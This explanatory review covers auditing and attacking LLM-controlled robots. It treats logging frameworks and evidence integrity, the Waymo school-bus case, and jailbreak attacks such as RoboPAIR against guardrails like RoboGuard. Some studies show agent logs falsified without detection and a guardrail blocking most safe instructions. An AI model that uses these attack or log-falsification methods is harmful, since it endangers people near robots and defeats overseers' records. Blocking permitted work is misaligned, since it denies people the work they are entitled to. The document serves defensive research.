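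The reply is that verification, like any test against written requirements, misses requirements that nobody wrote down. An endoscope verified never to touch the wall could still miss a tumour. An explanation can expose a missing rule. If the hospital robot chose a bedside table because it was the nearest clear surface, a nurse who reads that reason can see at once that the robot has no rule about patients' reach. Verification is also slow for large networks, because its worst-case running time grows very fast with network size.

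Staff also have to make decisions that a proof can't settle. A nurse who sees the robot heading away from her ward has to decide whether to stop it. Even with a proof that it won't hit anyone, she can't tell whether it's lost, so she needs to know about the lift. This argument only supports true explanations, because a false one could lead her to stop a sound plan or allow a bad one, when she might have been more careful with no explanation.

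Verification is the stronger evidence for hazards that the hospital can specify in advance. When a plan is unexpected, staff need reasons, and these are easiest to trust when they come from the part of the system that made the decision. In Byrd and colleagues' hybrid planner, when a written precondition blocks a step, that precondition is the actual reason the robot didn't take it. The stated reasons for steps that the language model chose freely are not guaranteed to be the actual ones, so they still need testing.

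Engineers can also extract readable rules from a planner's behaviour. Bianchi and colleagues learned logical rules from fewer than 800 recorded runs of a simulated robot that collects rocks, using concepts such as a rock's distance and how likely it is to be valuable. They have also used this approach to explain neural networks that drive cars. Such rules summarise what a system did in the recorded runs, but the system may have acted for other reasons. Before staff rely on the rules, testers should check whether they also predict the robot's behaviour in situations the recordings didn't include.

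## What must be recorded for a robot's actions to be audited?

Suppose a patient falls ill after taking tablets from a tray that the hospital robot delivered. The hospital has to find out what the robot did, whether it broke a rule, and who was responsible. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability, the aim, means that someone can determine whether the system complied with the rules and, if it didn't, who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this determination. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence.

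Nian's team argues that an agent must be auditable to be accountable. This claim depends on their narrow definition of accountability, since a manufacturer that keeps no logs can still accept financial responsibility for injuries.

### The five dimensions

In this framework, an auditor determines what the robot did, in what context, whether the action complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each of these findings depends on a different quality of the record.

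| Dimension | Auditor's question | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone tell whether it broke a rule? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
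| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 |

The main metrics can be misleading alone, so the team pairs each with another. For action recoverability, the second metric is record fidelity. If $n$ relevant actions appear in the log, reconstructing action $i$ takes $m_i$ facts, and the log contains $r_i$ of them, then

$$\text{RF} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{r_1}{m_1} + \dots + \frac{r_n}{m_n}\right).$$

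Suppose an auditor needs five facts to reconstruct a handover: the time, the place, the tray, the recipient, and whether the gripper opened. A log that records only the time and place of every handover covers 100% of the actions, but its record fidelity is 40% because it contains two of the five facts.

Lifecycle coverage is the share of a task's phases that the log covers. Phases include waiting for a lift, planning again after a failure, and driving under remote control. If a log covers nine of a delivery's ten phases, the coverage is 90%, whether the missing phase is a two-second wait at a door or 20 minutes of remote control by an engineer. The second metric, gap burden, distinguishes these cases by adding up the missing time or steps. An auditor can't tell from either metric whether a missing phase went unrecorded or never happened. The robot may have to record the start and end of each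 phase to settle that, and Nian and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

A chain of responsibility runs from whatever carried out the action back to whoever started it. For the tray, the chain might be the motion controller, the planner, the ward tablet and the nurse who placed the order. If the log always records the first three but never the nurse, the share of complete chains is zero, although the average recovered chain has three of the four links.

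The four levels of integrity describe how hard it is to change the log unnoticed.

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Someone with access can edit an entry unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects their content |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links that follow it |
| 3 | Digitally signed | An outsider can verify the entries without relying on the robot's own system |

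A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the hospital should regularly give the latest hash to another party.

A system counts as auditable if it meets a threshold on all five dimensions. The definition includes no guidance on where to set these thresholds. A hospital, for example, might reasonably require a complete record of every handover but tolerate gaps in the record of an empty corridor.

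### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose the hospital adopts the rule "no handover without a nurse's confirmation". For each handover in the log, a program that checks the rule needs to find an earlier confirmation for the same tray.

| What the log contains for tray 12 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Confirmation at 14:05:02, handover at 14:05:10 | Complied |
| Handover at 14:05:10, confirmation at 14:05:15 | Violated |
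| Handover at 14:05:10, confirmation field marked "none" | Violated |
| Handover at 14:05:10, no confirmation field | Undecidable |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. If the log is trustworthy, "None" is evidence that the robot let go of the tray without permission. A log with no confirmation field doesn't show whether the nurse confirmed any of the handovers.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. Let $\pi$ be a rule, $F_\pi$ the set of fields needed to check it, and $\mathcal{L}$ the record. If some field in $F_\pi$ is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, then

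$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot,$$

where $\bot$ means undecidable. The proof is short, because a rule counts as decidable only if the record contains all the fields it needs. The authors admit that the result isn't deep, but it has practical consequences. The hospital could log 10,000 handovers with every motor command and still be unable to check one of them against its rule. If three of its 20 rules depend on the confirmation, this one omission lowers the share of decidable rules to 85%. Nobody can add the field afterwards, so the hospital should list the fields that its rules require before it buys the robot.

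The proposition covers only rules that a program can check from recorded fields. An investigator might see the nurse nod in the robot's video and settle that one case by judgement. A program can't check a rule such as "don't embarrass the patient", however many fields the log has.

Nian's team thinks blocking bad actions matters, but argues that people will also need to know why the system blocked one action and allowed another, and who overrode it. For example, a robot could keep its gripper closed until a nurse confirms a handover. If a patient receives the wrong tray, a hospital with no record of confirmations can't show that the gripper's lock worked that day.

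### What the experiments measured

Nian and colleagues support the framework with three studies of software agents, all using their own tools. In the first, a program scanned the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects, reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model. The team reasons that such systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records of what their tools did.

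That is plausible, but the scan measured security, so it doesn't show how well any of the six projects logs its actions. The count is also rough. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier, and when the team scanned another project with a later version of the program, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

The second study tested a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, applies the rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The program blocked all 48 attacks in the team's test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and 1% of calls took more than 23.1 milliseconds. That would hardly slow a planner that takes seconds to respond, so the study shows that level 3 records are practical for software agents. However, the records identified only the component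 that made each call and its session, not everyone further up the chain.

The third study tested a way to identify which language model wrote a passage when the logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each model's text, which an auditor with the right key can later detect. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82–87% of the text units correctly. In a harder test, where the researchers had removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5–24.5% on a measure of attribution by agent, although other methods scored at most 4.2%. The signal exists only in generated text, so it might show which of two language models wrote a robot's plan, but not whether the arm followed the plan or whether a nurse confirmed the handover.

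No study assessed a single working system on all five dimensions and reached a verdict, which the team lists as a limitation. The results show that parts of an audit are feasible for software, but the complete audit has not been tested.

### An untouched log can be incomplete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the framework from single actions to the general claims that suppliers and hospitals make, such as "a nurse confirms every handover". To make a claim auditable, someone has to specify four things before looking at the evidence: the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and how the verdict will be determined from those records.

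For the robot, the claim might become: "Before every handover of a medicine tray on Ward 3 in March, a signed-in nurse confirmed that tray, as version 2 of the handover rule requires." The hospital could check this against the logs of the robot, the server that receives nurses' confirmations, and a barcode scanner at the ward door. Zhao's example is a firm's email agent, but the same situations can arise on the ward.

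| Tray | Records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | All three logs agree, and the confirmation came first | This handover complied |
| 23 | The robot logged a handover and a "yes" on its own screen; the server's complete log has no confirmation | Violation, so the claim is contradicted |
| 31 | The robot logged a handover, but the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| 40 | The scanner registered the tray, but the robot's signed log doesn't mention it | Undecidable, since a porter may have carried it |

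One violation is enough to contradict the claim. Supporting it requires evidence that the records include every handover and that each one complied.

Zhao adds three conditions for such support. The first is coverage, which means an independent record must be able to reveal any action the agent left out of its own log. The second is that a person's approval must apply to the exact action. A general "yes" on the robot's screen doesn't establish that the nurse approved tray 23, especially if the robot's software wrote the only record of that "yes". The third is completeness, which signatures and hash chains can't prove.

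The argument for the third condition compares two possible histories. In one, the robot made 40 handovers and a nurse confirmed them all. In the other, it also made a 41st that no nurse confirmed and its software never logged. The signed log is identical in both histories, so a method that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both. Only "undecidable" avoids an error, because "supported" would be false in the second history and "contradicted" would be false in the first. The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate, which a hospital would have to check for its own scanner.

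In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found experimental evidence of this weakness by making a coding agent's software falsify its own log as it ran. The software left out a reply from the language model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the entries after the software wrote them.

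Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 unmodified runs, 19 records had such gaps, although each looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

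Comparing a log with a second record detects alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. When the team altered one item in each of 115 logs, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The team then compared the agent's log with a second log, kept outside the agent's software, of the messages sent to and from the model. In a test on new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

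These were all coding tasks, in which the important events pass through a few channels that software can copy. A robot's messages pass through similar channels, but its physical effects don't. A hospital may already have other records to compare with the robot's, such as those from electronic doors, lifts and barcode scanners. These records could show that the robot entered Ward 4 at 14:03, but not how hard it gripped a patient's hand.

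### What a robot's record needs

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that auditing robots may require dimensions beyond their five. Even those five require more data for a robot, because a command doesn't determine what happens. After the command "put down tray", the tray may be on the desk, on the floor or still in the gripper.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store data from their sensors and internal systems. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, developed this into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

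| Data | Question it could answer | Place in the 2022 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor readings | Was there a cup of tea on the desk? | Optional fields |
| Commanded and actual position of each motor | Did the arm do what the software told it to? | Optional fields |
| Time on the robot's clock and on the recorder's | In what order did things happen? | Required |
| Decision and its reason | Why did the robot choose the bedside table? | Optional field |
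| Versions of the model, map and rules | Did an update come before the mistake? | Optional version number for the robot as a whole |
| World state, meaning the facts that the planner used | Did the planner have Ward 3 in the wrong place? | No dedicated field |

Manufacturers can add their own fields, and every field in the operational records is optional except times and bookkeeping such as record length. This flexibility makes sense because the standard has to fit very different robots, but a recorder could follow the draft and still lack a field that a hospital's rule depends on.

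Comparing commands with movements helps an investigator tell a planning mistake from a mechanical one. Suppose the tray hits the edge of a desk after the software told the arm to stop at a height of 80 centimetres. A log of commands alone would not show where the arm actually stopped. If it stopped at 70, the investigator should examine the motor and whatever was pushing on the arm. If it stopped at 80 and the desk is 85 centimetres high, the fault is more likely in the perception software, the map or the plan.

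Several devices record the evidence, so their clocks must agree. In the first row of the handover table, the confirmation came eight seconds before the handover. If the ward's server recorded one time and the robot the other, and their clocks could be ten seconds apart, the nurse may have confirmed after the handover. An auditor would again be unable to tell whether the rule was followed, even though no field is missing. The draft's two timestamps reveal any difference between the robot's clock and its recorder's, but the hospital also has to synchronise the clocks in the server, the doors and the scanners.

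Each delivery's record should identify the versions in use and include the facts about the world that the planner relied on, so that investigators can explain a mistake even after the software has changed. If a technician swaps Ward 3 and Ward 4 on the map and someone corrects the error the next day, an investigator who looks at the current map will find nothing wrong. Al-Refai and colleagues also ask for versioned rules and for documentation of every update to the system's memory or knowledge.

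Collecting all this data is difficult because the parts of a robot work at different speeds and in different places. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) describes an architecture in which planning runs at a low rate on large computers away from the robot, while control loops on the robot run thousands of times a second. A loop that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond per cycle, which is too short for an 8.3-millisecond check on every command. A recorder can copy motor data without delaying the loop, and the slower check can be limited to the planner's decisions.

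IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, covers accident investigation in IEEE 7001, its 2021 standard on transparency. According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators of driverless-car accidents had often worked with simple recorders that showed what went wrong but not why. The standard sets separate levels of transparency for groups such as users, certifiers and investigators. In the draft version, the levels for investigators of robot accidents were roughly these, each building on the one before:

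| Level | What the robot's makers provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A timestamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

A buyer should ask which level a robot reaches and for which group, because under the draft a robot could comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, and for users a manual was enough to do that. The levels for investigators don't cover protection against tampering, so a robot could reach level 5 with a log that anyone can edit.

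*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives an example of a level 4 entry in which a robot recorded that it detected a worker 1.5 metres away, that it chose to stop, and why. An outside reviewer can compare the entry with a written safety rule without access to the robot's model. But the same system made the decision and wrote the entry, so the reviewer still needs other evidence that the worker was there and a separate test of whether the stated reason was the real one.

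Tools for viewing the log are useful. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that supervising a live robot is stressful and that events can happen very fast. The system's developers wanted to move back and forth through a recording, with a 3D reconstruction of the robot beside plots of its internal data.

People's testimony can fill gaps in the recorder's data. For example, only the nurse on the ward can say what she thought she was confirming. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a volunteer wearing a robotic exoskeleton. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their accounts alongside the black-box data.

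### The school bus in Austin

In a 2026 investigation of a driverless car, much depended on one recorded exchange. On 12 January, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A driverless Waymo car stopped for it, then drove past while the arms were still out. There was no crash. Someone who saw only the car's path would probably conclude that its software had failed to recognise a stopped school bus.

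However, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in its preliminary findings that the car stopped and then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that video showed the car had been the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

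Of the five dimensions, the video recorded the action, and the exchange recorded the context and a link in the chain of responsibility. Investigators could establish that a person had wrongly answered an appropriate query from the car. Without the exchange, they might have looked for the cause only in the car's software.

The exchange doesn't show why the worker answered "No", or whether the car should have followed an answer that conflicted with its own camera images. To explain the answer, investigators would need to know what was on the worker's screen, how clear and recent the images were, and how long the worker took to respond. To judge whether the car should have followed it, they would need the car's world state, including its software's confidence that the lights were flashing.

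The order of events matters too. In the NTSB's account, another vehicle passed the bus after the car sent its question and before the worker answered. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that passing vehicles prompted the question. Both could be true, since six vehicles passed the bus, including the Waymo. Synchronised timestamps would show whether traffic could have influenced the car's question, the worker's answer, or both.

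Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses that school year. Reports of such incidents continued, and according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), federal regulators were investigating in November 2026 whether the company's software fix had worked. Regulators can't tell this from a count of illegal passes, because better recognition software might not have prevented the January case, which followed a person's mistake. For each incident, they need to know which software version the car was running and whether anyone had advised it.

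### Privacy, storage and attackers

A hospital robot that records enough for an audit will also record patients in bed. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how a system collects evidence. They suggest that designers record selectively, remove personal details, encrypt the rest, or keep hashes in place of the data. For example, the long-term log could contain only the hash of each camera image, while the image itself is kept in a restricted store. If the hospital later produced the image, an auditor could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it. Once the hospital deletes the image, though, the hash can't be used to recover what was in it. The researchers say they haven't established which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

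*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping complete logs for a fixed initial period, and longer if an incident needs investigation. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers agreements under which they store no data by default. If a robot's planner uses a cloud model under such an agreement, the provider may have nothing to give investigators, so the hospital or the robot's supplier has to keep its own copy of the model's inputs and outputs.

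Some kinds of data take far more storage than others. Suppose a robot works 12 hours a day with four cameras, each producing 4 megabits per second. The video takes about 86 gigabytes a day. Recording the commanded and actual positions of 20 motors 1,000 times a second, at four bytes per value, adds about 7 gigabytes. If the robot makes 30 deliveries a day and each needs 100 kilobytes to record decisions, confirmations and versions, those records take only 3 megabytes a day, or about 1.1 gigabytes a year.

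The black box in the 2022 draft overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. With one terabyte, the robot in this example would lose its video and motor data after about 11 days. The hospital could keep the small records for years and save the large ones whenever the robot collides with something or someone presses the stop button. This works for accidents that people notice, but if a patient complains three weeks later about a wrong tray, the video will be gone and the hospital will have to rely on the small records.

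Logs also attract attackers. They can contain patients' names and the commands that open doors, and an intruder may want to edit them to hide what happened. The draft's black box only receives data from the robot, so someone who breaks into it can't use that link to steer the robot. But a compromised robot can send it false data. The draft's checksum detects accidental damage, but it isn't cryptographic, so someone who edits an entry can compute a new one. This is level 0 on Nian's scale. Signed entries, with copies stored away from the robot, would be much harder to falsify.

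The one-way link also conflicts with one of the draft's aims, to let a user ask the robot why it just did something. To answer from the black box, the robot would have to read from it, which the draft acknowledges would break the one-way rule. The hospital could avoid the conflict by giving the explanation software a separate copy of the data.

A second, independent log gives attackers another target and creates another privacy risk. Zhao proposes limiting the log to the fields the rule requires, and restricting who can read it and for how long. For the handover rule, the ward's server needs to record the nurse's identity, the tray number and the time, but not a picture of the patient.

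## How is resistance to attack measured?

Attack resistance includes withstanding attacks, detecting them and recovering from them. Researchers mostly measure how well a robot withstands attacks, by attacking its planner and counting the attempts that succeed.

Tests with random faults can't replace these attacks, because a random test estimates the average failure rate over the conditions the tester samples, whereas an attacker looks for the condition with the highest failure rate and uses it repeatedly. Suppose a hospital robot correctly handles 999 of 1,000 possible wordings of an order and always mishandles the remaining one. It fails 0.1% of the time when wordings are chosen at random, but every time when an attacker has found the bad wording and uses it.

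An attacker can tamper with training data to build a backdoor into a model, so that it works normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular object. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that attackers deliberately preserve a model's normal performance, so good results on ordinary tasks don't show that the model is trustworthy.

### Where an attacker can get in

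Liu and colleagues reviewed 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies published up to August 2026. They classify an attack by the earliest point at which the attacker corrupts something the robot relies on, and distinguish 12 such entry points, eight of which are outside the planner's own reasoning and commands. A study can count towards several entry points.

| Entry point | Example in the hospital | Attack studies | Defence studies |
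|---|---|---|---|
| User instructions | A visitor talks the planner into an unsafe delivery | 15 | 8 |
| Text and objects in the scene | The planner treats a poster as an order | 10 | 5 |
| Sensors | The camera receives a distorted image | 29 | 20 |
| Description of the world | Someone falsifies the robot's recorded position | 4 | 8 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | A false record of a past delivery affects later ones | 2 | 2 |
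| Training data and model files | The supplier's model contains a backdoor | 16 | 12 |
| Network and cloud services | A forged message reaches the planner | 6 | 2 |
| Other robots | A compromised robot reports that a corridor is clear | 4 | 4 |

The remaining entry points are the model's internal reasoning, the plan, the commands that carry it out, and the execution of the movement. Of the 61 defence studies, 46 cover the commands.

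These counts show how much researchers have studied each type of attack, not how dangerous it is. Only two attack studies cover memory, although *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated unsafe behaviour among the results of corrupting it. A false memory can keep affecting deliveries long after the attack ends.

The entry point also determines which defence can help. If the camera reads a poster correctly and the planner obeys it, the planner needs a rule about whose instructions to follow, and better vision won't help. That rule won't help if a distorted image makes a chair look like empty floor. A supplier's good results against hostile instructions are therefore no evidence that the system resists attacks through posters, cameras or forged messages.

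### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. To interpret it, a buyer needs to know what the attacker knew, how many attempts they made, whether they adapted to the defence, and what counted as success.

Researchers describe an attacker's knowledge as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) defines a black-box attacker as someone who can only give the robot ordinary inputs, such as speech or text. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which language model the robot uses and which skills it has. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's internal parameters. Huang and colleagues consider white-box attacks the least practical, since they usually require an insider or a major leak, but the most useful for finding the worst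 case. In the hospital, a visitor would normally be a black-box attacker and a former technician a grey-box one.

An adaptive attacker observes how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. If a tester prepares attacks against an unguarded robot and then replays them against a guarded one, the defence may look stronger than it is. The tester must also say what counts as one attempt, because it could be one message or a long search that ends in one message.

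Success can mean an unsafe plan or an unsafe outcome. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting both. For $N$ attacks, if $n_{\text{plan}}$ produce a plan that meets the attacker's goal and $n_{\text{exec}}$ achieve that goal in the physical world, the two rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{plan}} = \frac{n_{\text{plan}}}{N}, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{exec}} = \frac{n_{\text{exec}}}{N}.$$

Suppose 40 of 100 attacks make the hospital robot plan to block a fire exit, but it reaches and blocks the exit in only 25. The planning rate is 40% and the execution rate is 25%. The other 15 plans may have failed because a door was shut or a bumper sensor stopped the robot. The execution rate can also be higher than the planning rate, because an attacker who sends forged commands straight to the motors can cause harm without changing the plan.

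### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks a language model's plans before a robot carries them out. An engineer first gives RoboGuard general rules. In the tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.

A language model then applies the rules to the robot's map, which lists nearby places and objects and the connections between them. It writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. This model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so an attacker can't simply talk it out of a rule. If the hospital robot's map showed a chemical spill in the east corridor, one constraint could be

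$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{east corridor}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". RoboGuard requires all the constraints to hold together:

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and".

Next, a program turns $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time. If the machine ends in a permitted state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a plan that meets the constraints and follows the original where it can. If an attacker got the planner to propose driving through the spill, RoboGuard would reject that plan.

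Ravichandran's team tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose planner used GPT-4o. They chose seven harmful behaviours, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and wrote ten versions of each. They ran each version in three simulated environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the planner complies.

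| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, sees only inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, also sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, also sees the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| Adaptive RoboPAIR, also sees both | – | 5.2% |

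The fall in the attack success rate from 92.3% to 2.3% is far too large to be chance. The rate was more than twice as high, at 5.2%, when the attacker could adapt and see both the map and the constraints. The team calls this attacker white-box, but it lacked the language model's internal parameters, which a white-box attacker would have under Huang's definition. An insider with those parameters might therefore succeed more often.

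On the physical robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when there was no guardrail and with none when RoboGuard was running. With only 35 trials, the true success rate against RoboGuard could be as high as about 8%.

The robot completed all ten safe tasks, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area, both with and without RoboGuard. With so few tasks, a guardrail that wrongly blocked one safe task in 20 would still have about a 60% chance of allowing all ten. RoboGuard makes one extra call to a language model for each check, using about 4,300 tokens (short pieces of text). An adaptive attack took 15 calls and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens.

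### Tests by other teams

In 2026 three other teams tested RoboGuard, and RoboPAIR succeeded more often in all of their tests.

| Test | What counted as success | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulation | Unsafe plan | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Same seven behaviours, new prompts | Harmful outcome in the plan | 98.6% | 5.7% |
| Single images of hazardous scenes | Model accepts the instruction | 81.1% | 31.1% |
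| Simulated household | Harm in the simulator | 49.7% | 29.4% |

The 5.7% figure comes from *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), in which four of 70 attacks succeeded. Chance could explain the difference from the original 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's constraints and its verdict on each action, the attack success rate rose to 10%.

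The image test is from *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It used a newer model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and asked it only to accept or deny each instruction, so the 31.1% doesn't measure how often a robot would have acted. RoboGuard sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently" when it translated an instruction into robot actions, which removed the evidence of danger.

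Yeke's team also tried an attack that describes a harmful action in innocent terms. It succeeded 94.4% of the time, with or without RoboGuard. The other two attacks rarely worked, so RoboGuard's average security score over all four was 65%. That average would mislead a hospital, since an attacker can choose the method that works best. Testers should report the success rate of the strongest attack as well as the average.

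The household test comes from *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guardrails. They ran 300 unsafe instructions under each of five attacks, and 300 safe instructions to measure how often the guardrails blocked ordinary work. The results below are for a planner that used DeepSeek-V3.2. Llama Guard and EMBGuard are models trained to recognise danger, and in this test they read only the text of the instruction.

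| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | – |
| AgentSpec | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| MADRA | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboGuard | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| RoboSafe | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it blocked three-quarters of the safe instructions. With GPT-4o as the planner, it cut harm to 5.8% but blocked 91% of safe instructions. At that rate, it would stop about 27 of a hospital's 30 daily deliveries. RoboGuard blocked few safe instructions, but tasks took 2.8 times as long with GPT-4o and 15 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2. The longer delay would make the guardrail unusable for a ten-minute delivery.

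Wang's results also show why bypass rate, the share of attacks in which a guardrail never intervenes, is a poor substitute for measuring harm. With GPT-4o, RoboGuard had a bypass rate of 82%, meaning it intervened in only 18% of attacks, but the share of attacks that ended in harm fell by 24 percentage points, from 47.7% to 23.9%. RoboGuard therefore probably also changed the outcome of some attacks that the team counted as bypasses. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to make the planner write a new plan.

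Taheri and colleagues also built an alternative, RuleGraph. It splits an instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones and plans for the rest. It then writes and checks a separate plan for each safety rule and merges the plans in stages, checking them again each time. None of 70 attacks succeeded against it, even when the attacker could see its internal decisions. The difference between seven successes against RoboGuard and none against RuleGraph is unlikely to be due to chance, though zero in 70 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4%.

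RuleGraph's advantage was larger on 97 long instructions, most of which mixed safe and unsafe requests. One was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. RuleGraph handled 84% of the 97 correctly, compared with 16% for RoboGuard. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate set that contained no danger. However, it makes many more calls to a language model, because it runs a separate cycle of planning and checking for each rule.

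### What happens after a hundred attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At 2.5% per attempt, the probability that the attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 0.92$. It passes 50% by the 28th attempt. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the hospital would need a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Demonstrating that rate would take roughly 5,800 trials without a successful attack, compared with the 210 trials per attack in RoboGuard's evaluation.

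In that evaluation, each adaptive attempt was a complete search with 15 calls to a language model. A hundred attempts would therefore take 1,500 calls, which a program can make without human effort.

Attempts often aren't independent, though. Suppose a guardrail covers 40 hazards, always blocks 39 of them and always misses one. An attack on a randomly chosen hazard succeeds 2.5% of the time. An attacker who picks one hazard at random and tries it 100 times still has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding, because every attempt gives the same result. An attacker who tries each hazard in turn is certain to succeed within 40 attempts, and can then repeat the successful attack at will.

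Attacks on RoboGuard may be closer to this example than to independent attempts. Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past it to an incorrect constraint. Since RoboGuard generates its constraints from the rules and the map, a mistake could persist as long as the map stays the same. Testers should therefore report how many different hazards and places they tried, as well as the total number of attempts, and repeat every successful attack to see whether it keeps working.

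### What a proof can and can't guarantee

Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the plan RoboGuard returns always satisfies its constraints, whatever plan the language model proposed. Testing could not establish this, because tests cover only the attacks that somebody tried. But the proof does not show that the constraints match what the designer meant, and the team acknowledges that safety depends on this.

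For the oven instruction, RoboGuard's language model wrote a constraint that forbade turning the oven off, when it should have forbidden leaving it on. The checker applied this constraint correctly and so approved a dangerous plan. In another of Taheri's cases, a constraint prevented the robot from switching off a carbon monoxide detector but not from unplugging it and carrying it away. Asking the model to reason step by step before it writes the constraints reduces attack success. When Ravichandran's team removed this reasoning, attack success in a simulated office building rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

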